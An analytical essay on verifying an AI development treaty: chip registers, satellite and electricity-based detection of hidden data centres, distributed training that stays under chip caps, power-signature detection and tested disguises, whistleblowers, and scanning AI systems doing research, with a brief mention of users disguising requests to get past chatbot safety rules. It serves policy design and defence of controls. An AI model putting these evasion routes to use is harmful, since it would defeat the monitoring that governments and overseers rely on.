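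Even a very good register could miss enough chips to be dangerous. If officials found 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would remain. A project with all of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week, if each matched an H100. Nobody is likely to have gathered so many in secret, since they would need about as much electricity as a small city. But Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total, since selling millions of registered chips next year would lower that share without making the hidden chips less capable.

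Future chips could report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Light can travel at most 150 km and back in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. This is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but not to identify the building it is in. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could move the chip and have another machine answer from the expected place. Rahman also points out that most chips already in use lack the firmware they would need to report their location.

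### Searching for undeclared data centres

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers hospitals use, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones.

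Those results are for companies that weren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that was trying to hide might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. According to the earlier table, a site with 10,000 of them could exceed the Scher draft's cap in 35 hours.

Hiding a data center creates practical problems. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which a government runs 100,000 H100s under the sea. This is possible in principle, but people would have to repair the hardware. Rahman reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about two failures an hour. A data center in an old mine would be much easier to maintain, though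 the builders would have to disguise the excavation and the power supply.

#### Looking for electricity

Parshall tries to find much smaller sites through the power grid. Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They use it day and night, while most businesses use far less at night. In one sample of 796 buildings with a heavy average load, only six drew power nearly as steadily as a training cluster, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out.

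Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 chips use.

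The comparison is more encouraging for a government policing its own citizens than for one that suspects a rival government. Parshall assumes that the meter readings are genuine and leaves out sites with their own generators. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could alter the utility's records or put the cluster on a military base with its own power plant. Altering the records consistently would take some effort, because the readings at every level of the network have to add up. American inspectors would probably still want their own meters in Chinese substations, and China would want the same in the United States. Neither army would like giving a rival a detailed map of its electricity supply.

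### Training spread over many sites

Someone breaking the rules doesn't need to keep all the chips in one building. In ordinary training, thousands of chips share their results after every step, so they need very fast connections. With low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them.

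The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the computing goes to waste. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much. It assumes that every site stays below the 16-chip limit and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. The first column below counts only the operations that remain after the losses from splitting up the run. The last column is usually lower still, because sites with little memory have to train a smaller model than is ideal for that much computing:

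| Operations left after splitting losses | Sites | Cost of hardware | Size of an efficient ordinary run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is a problem for the Scher draft, because a rich individual could afford to break its cap. (The two-site run's last figure is higher because the run slightly overshoots its target.) The last row is more reassuring, because a run spread over thousands of small sites wastes more than 90% of its computing, counting both kinds of loss, and its hardware costs as much as a large company.

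The higher figures are uncertain because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the experiments behind Rahman's efficiency estimates involved no more than 16 copies of a model. Faster connections make such runs much easier. Parshall modified the simulator, gave each site a connection of one gigabit per second, and found that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs between 124 and 298 sites.

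#### How many inspections it would take

The surest hiding place for a small cluster is behind the meter of a large electricity user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips. If k of H possible hosts contain a cluster, the number of random inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly

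n = H × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Inspectors can find large distributed runs much more easily than small ones. Finding a run of 10²⁶ operations spread across about 130 sites takes fewer than 3,000 inspections a year for two years. That is feasible, since American workplace safety inspectors carry out about 30,000 a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and finding it takes about 24,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁴ operations, which the Scher draft forbids, needs only two sites, and the formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year.

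This assumes that an inspector always recognises a cluster and that the owner can't move it in time. If inspectors missed half of the clusters they visited, they would need many more visits.

Monitoring internet traffic would help much less. Rahman calculates that a site can take part in a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations with under 40 megabits per second of traffic, less than an average American household's connection can carry. The owner can also encrypt the traffic and vary its timing. Rahman recommends limiting memory instead. Fifty older A100 chips stay just under the draft's limit on speed but have three times as much memory as 16 H100s, so each site can train a larger model. Capping the memory of unregistered clusters at that of 16 H100s would force a cheat to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

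Rahman rates chip registers and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups, but rates no measure above medium against a state. Rahman and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that officials may lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. It also cites the more fundamental objection that controlling AI computing would require total control of distributed computing. That objection is overstated for now, because a frontier run still needs thousands of specialised chips, but it would become serious if ordinary computers could do the same work.

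### What declared data centres are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. The simplest check is to switch the chips off and confirm that they draw no power, but that would shut down the permitted services running on them.

A less drastic approach is to check the owner's records. The owner logs every job, and inspectors choose some to rerun on other computers. If the results match, the chips probably did what the log describes. Inspectors also have to show that the logged jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, since the owner could leave forbidden jobs out of the log. To rerun a job, inspectors need the code and often the model's parameters, which may be among a country's most valuable secrets. They would have to work in a data centre that neither side could use to spy on the other, and Scher and Thiergart think building one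 would be hard.

#### Slower connections

Scher and Thiergart prefer a check that doesn't involve the code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer written questions, because sending text requires little data, but training a large model across several groups would be hard. Inspectors could set this up soon with existing networking equipment and monitor it with cameras.

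Low-communication training makes it harder to prevent training by limiting connection speeds. One full update to a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The 150-fold compression that Rahman assumes shrinks this to 13 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry in about 18 minutes. At 1 megabit per second it would take 30 hours. That slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 words or pieces of words a second, but it would be useless for video and perhaps too slow for a busy chatbot. Limiting connection speeds can therefore probably still work if compression improves, but the limits would have to be tighter and would hamper legitimate users more.

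#### Listening to the power supply

During training, chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Answering users' questions produces no regular cycle, because requests arrive at random. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the training cycle in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data when power was read at least twice a second, with false alarms 1% of the time.

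They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that succeeded was varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, the operator also needed between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computing to get the same result.

Scher and Thiergart had expected power readings to be easy to fool, so this is an improvement. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data centres, and real ones may behave differently. Other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect, because much of it consists of running the model to attempt tasks, which may look like ordinary use.

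#### Devices on chips

In the longer term, hardware attached to AI chips could check compliance. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor, sealed in a box with an AI chip, that could record what the chip does, control which other chips it communicates with, or stop it from working without a current licence. Opening the box would destroy the chip.

Such a device might show inspectors only whether the chip had complied with the rules, so it would expose far less than a review of the code. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing a basic version would take one to two years, and making enough of them would take another year. Engineers could fit it to chips already sold, but they would have to find those chips first. Each government would also need to believe that the other hadn't built in a back door. Establishing that trust may take longer than the engineering, since American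 and Chinese experts would have to examine the design in detail and agree that it was safe.

### Witnesses and spies

People can reveal activity that meters can't detect. A distributed project needs workers to buy the chips, wire the buildings and repair the machines. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a run with 130 sites would keep one or two technicians busy full time. Electricians and building staff might also notice something strange.

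A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one report that year, while a team of ten has a 10% chance. Governments can raise these odds by paying informants. The American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10–30% of the fines it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an AI treaty, governments could also offer asylum to the informant's family.

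Dictatorships are better at keeping people quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such programmes took effect. Spies can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A false accusation about a secret data centre could do similar harm between countries with nuclear weapons.

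### Checking that research has stopped

Research leaves fewer traces than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods and doesn't claim that they would be enough. The signs that officials could look for include:

- experiments that use AI chips
- the movements and jobs of people with rare skills
- notes, code and other records
- publications, and sudden gaps in them
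- unexplained purchases, chip rentals or hiring
- models that are better than the permitted methods should have produced

Chips are again the most visible sign, but a researcher may need very few. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to find about half of the algorithmic improvements in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which helps inspectors. A secret laboratory could discover a promising method with eight chips but might need thousands to find out whether it was worth using.

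Scher's most useful proposal is for inspectors to review the code for every large training run at declared data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group that tested a new method on the biggest clusters would then risk revealing it. The review can't stop the group from using hidden chips, but it would keep the method off most of the world's computing power.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face closer supervision because they have the staff and knowledge to break the rules. Inspectors could work in their offices full time, as American nuclear inspectors have at power plants since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if the systems were reliable. Staff could sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. Scher also considers lie detectors and sting operations, in which an undercover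 agent offers a researcher a job on a fake secret project. Lie detectors are unreliable, so a failed test should lead to further questions rather than an accusation.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would deter enough people to cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithmic efficiency would grow by at most 12% a year instead of tripling. Rahman's assumption of 50% a year is much more pessimistic. It seems safer for planning, because Scher describes the guess as speculative and the people who continued the research might be unusually talented or backed by a government.

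Many of these methods could be abused. A government could use software meant for monitoring researchers' computers to find dissidents, or call an inconvenient line of research a treaty violation. Scher recognises this risk. It is another reason to prefer whistleblower programmes, which intrude much less on everyone else.

#### When AI does the research

Checking compliance gets harder when AI systems can do most of the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and officials can interview those people, notice when they change jobs, or persuade one of them to talk. A project that used AI systems as its researchers could copy the best one in minutes, and would need only the model, enough chips and a handful of people to look after them.

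Officials could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers, because recording everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than recording everything a person writes. At declared data centres, other AI systems could scan users' questions and the answers they receive for forbidden research. This would expose a great deal about ordinary users unless the scanner passed on only suspicious cases. Users might also disguise their requests, as they already do to get round chatbots' safety rules.

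Another option is to let declared chips run only approved models. Inspectors would then have to decide which models can't do advanced research, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. A violator could also download a capable model and run it on undeclared chips that inspectors haven't found.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge, because they could house both the experiments and the AI systems that plan them. The recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that limits on research may soon become harder to verify. A treaty could still forbid companies to train AI systems that are better at research, but it couldn't erase copies that people had already made of existing ones.

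### How much certainty is enough

No combination of these checks would catch every breach, and whether an agreement could still work depends on what the checks are for. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty on medium-range missiles, the negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a missed breach matters only if it leads to a dangerous project that nobody discovers until it is too late to respond.

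Suppose that inspectors, spies and witnesses together have a 10% chance each month of exposing a covert project, and that governments need six months to stop it. If the project takes two years, they have 18 months in which to find it, and the chance that they succeed is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If it takes eight months, they have two months, and the chance falls to 19%. So the same inspectors could protect the world well against a slow project and badly against a fast one. Limiting the number of hidden chips is valuable even if some remain, because it makes any covert project slower.

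A very low cap also delays the point at which an undetected violation becomes dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break the Scher draft's rule but would be 500 times too small to be dangerous. Inspectors would struggle to catch it, but they would have a good chance of catching a run of 10²⁷. With 16-chip clusters, the larger run would need about 1,300 sites, and Parshall's method would find at least one of them with fewer than 300 inspections a year. Better algorithms would close the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ in 6.3 years if their efficiency tripled every year, and in 17 years if it rose by 50% a year.

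However, nobody knows where the danger begins. People who fear that one good idea could produce superintelligence from a few hundred chips can't rely on a wide gap. They need checks that detect nearly every breach, and no method described here can do that.

#### The shrinking time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the time available to respond to a violation shrinks during a pause. In its example, two countries stop developing AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it did so two years later, because it would then have far more chips. The other country therefore has to pay for better and better monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving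 the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth signing.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. The exact dates in Gan's results mean little because they depend on invented values for what each country has at stake. Gan also assumes that the stock of computing doubles every six months throughout, and a treaty that also limited chip production would slow that growth considerably. But the direction of the result seems right, and it suggests that a pause with no limit on new chips would become less stable each year.

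#### Deterring a cheat

Verification can also work by making a government decide not to cheat. Parshall borrows a rule from the theory of inspections. A rational government obeys if its chance of being caught is greater than

gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a secret frontier model equals the loss from the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a 90% chance, and at 99 times they need 99%. In Parshall's calculations, going from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, so high certainty may be easier to reach than it sounds. But a leader who believes that superintelligence would let him rule the world may not fear any penalty, so a treaty also needs a way to stop the project before it succeeds.

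War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, explains that each additional check can reveal strategically valuable information, but protecting that information leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use those doubts to demand more checks. Better AI may not solve this problem, because software that is good at spotting violations in a rival's data will also be good at extracting the rival's secrets.

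Governments could reduce disagreement over whether these methods work by testing them before they are needed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team that would try to defeat the checks and publish its results even when a method failed. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small test, such as hiding a few clusters from each other in an agreed area and timing how long each side takes to find the other's.
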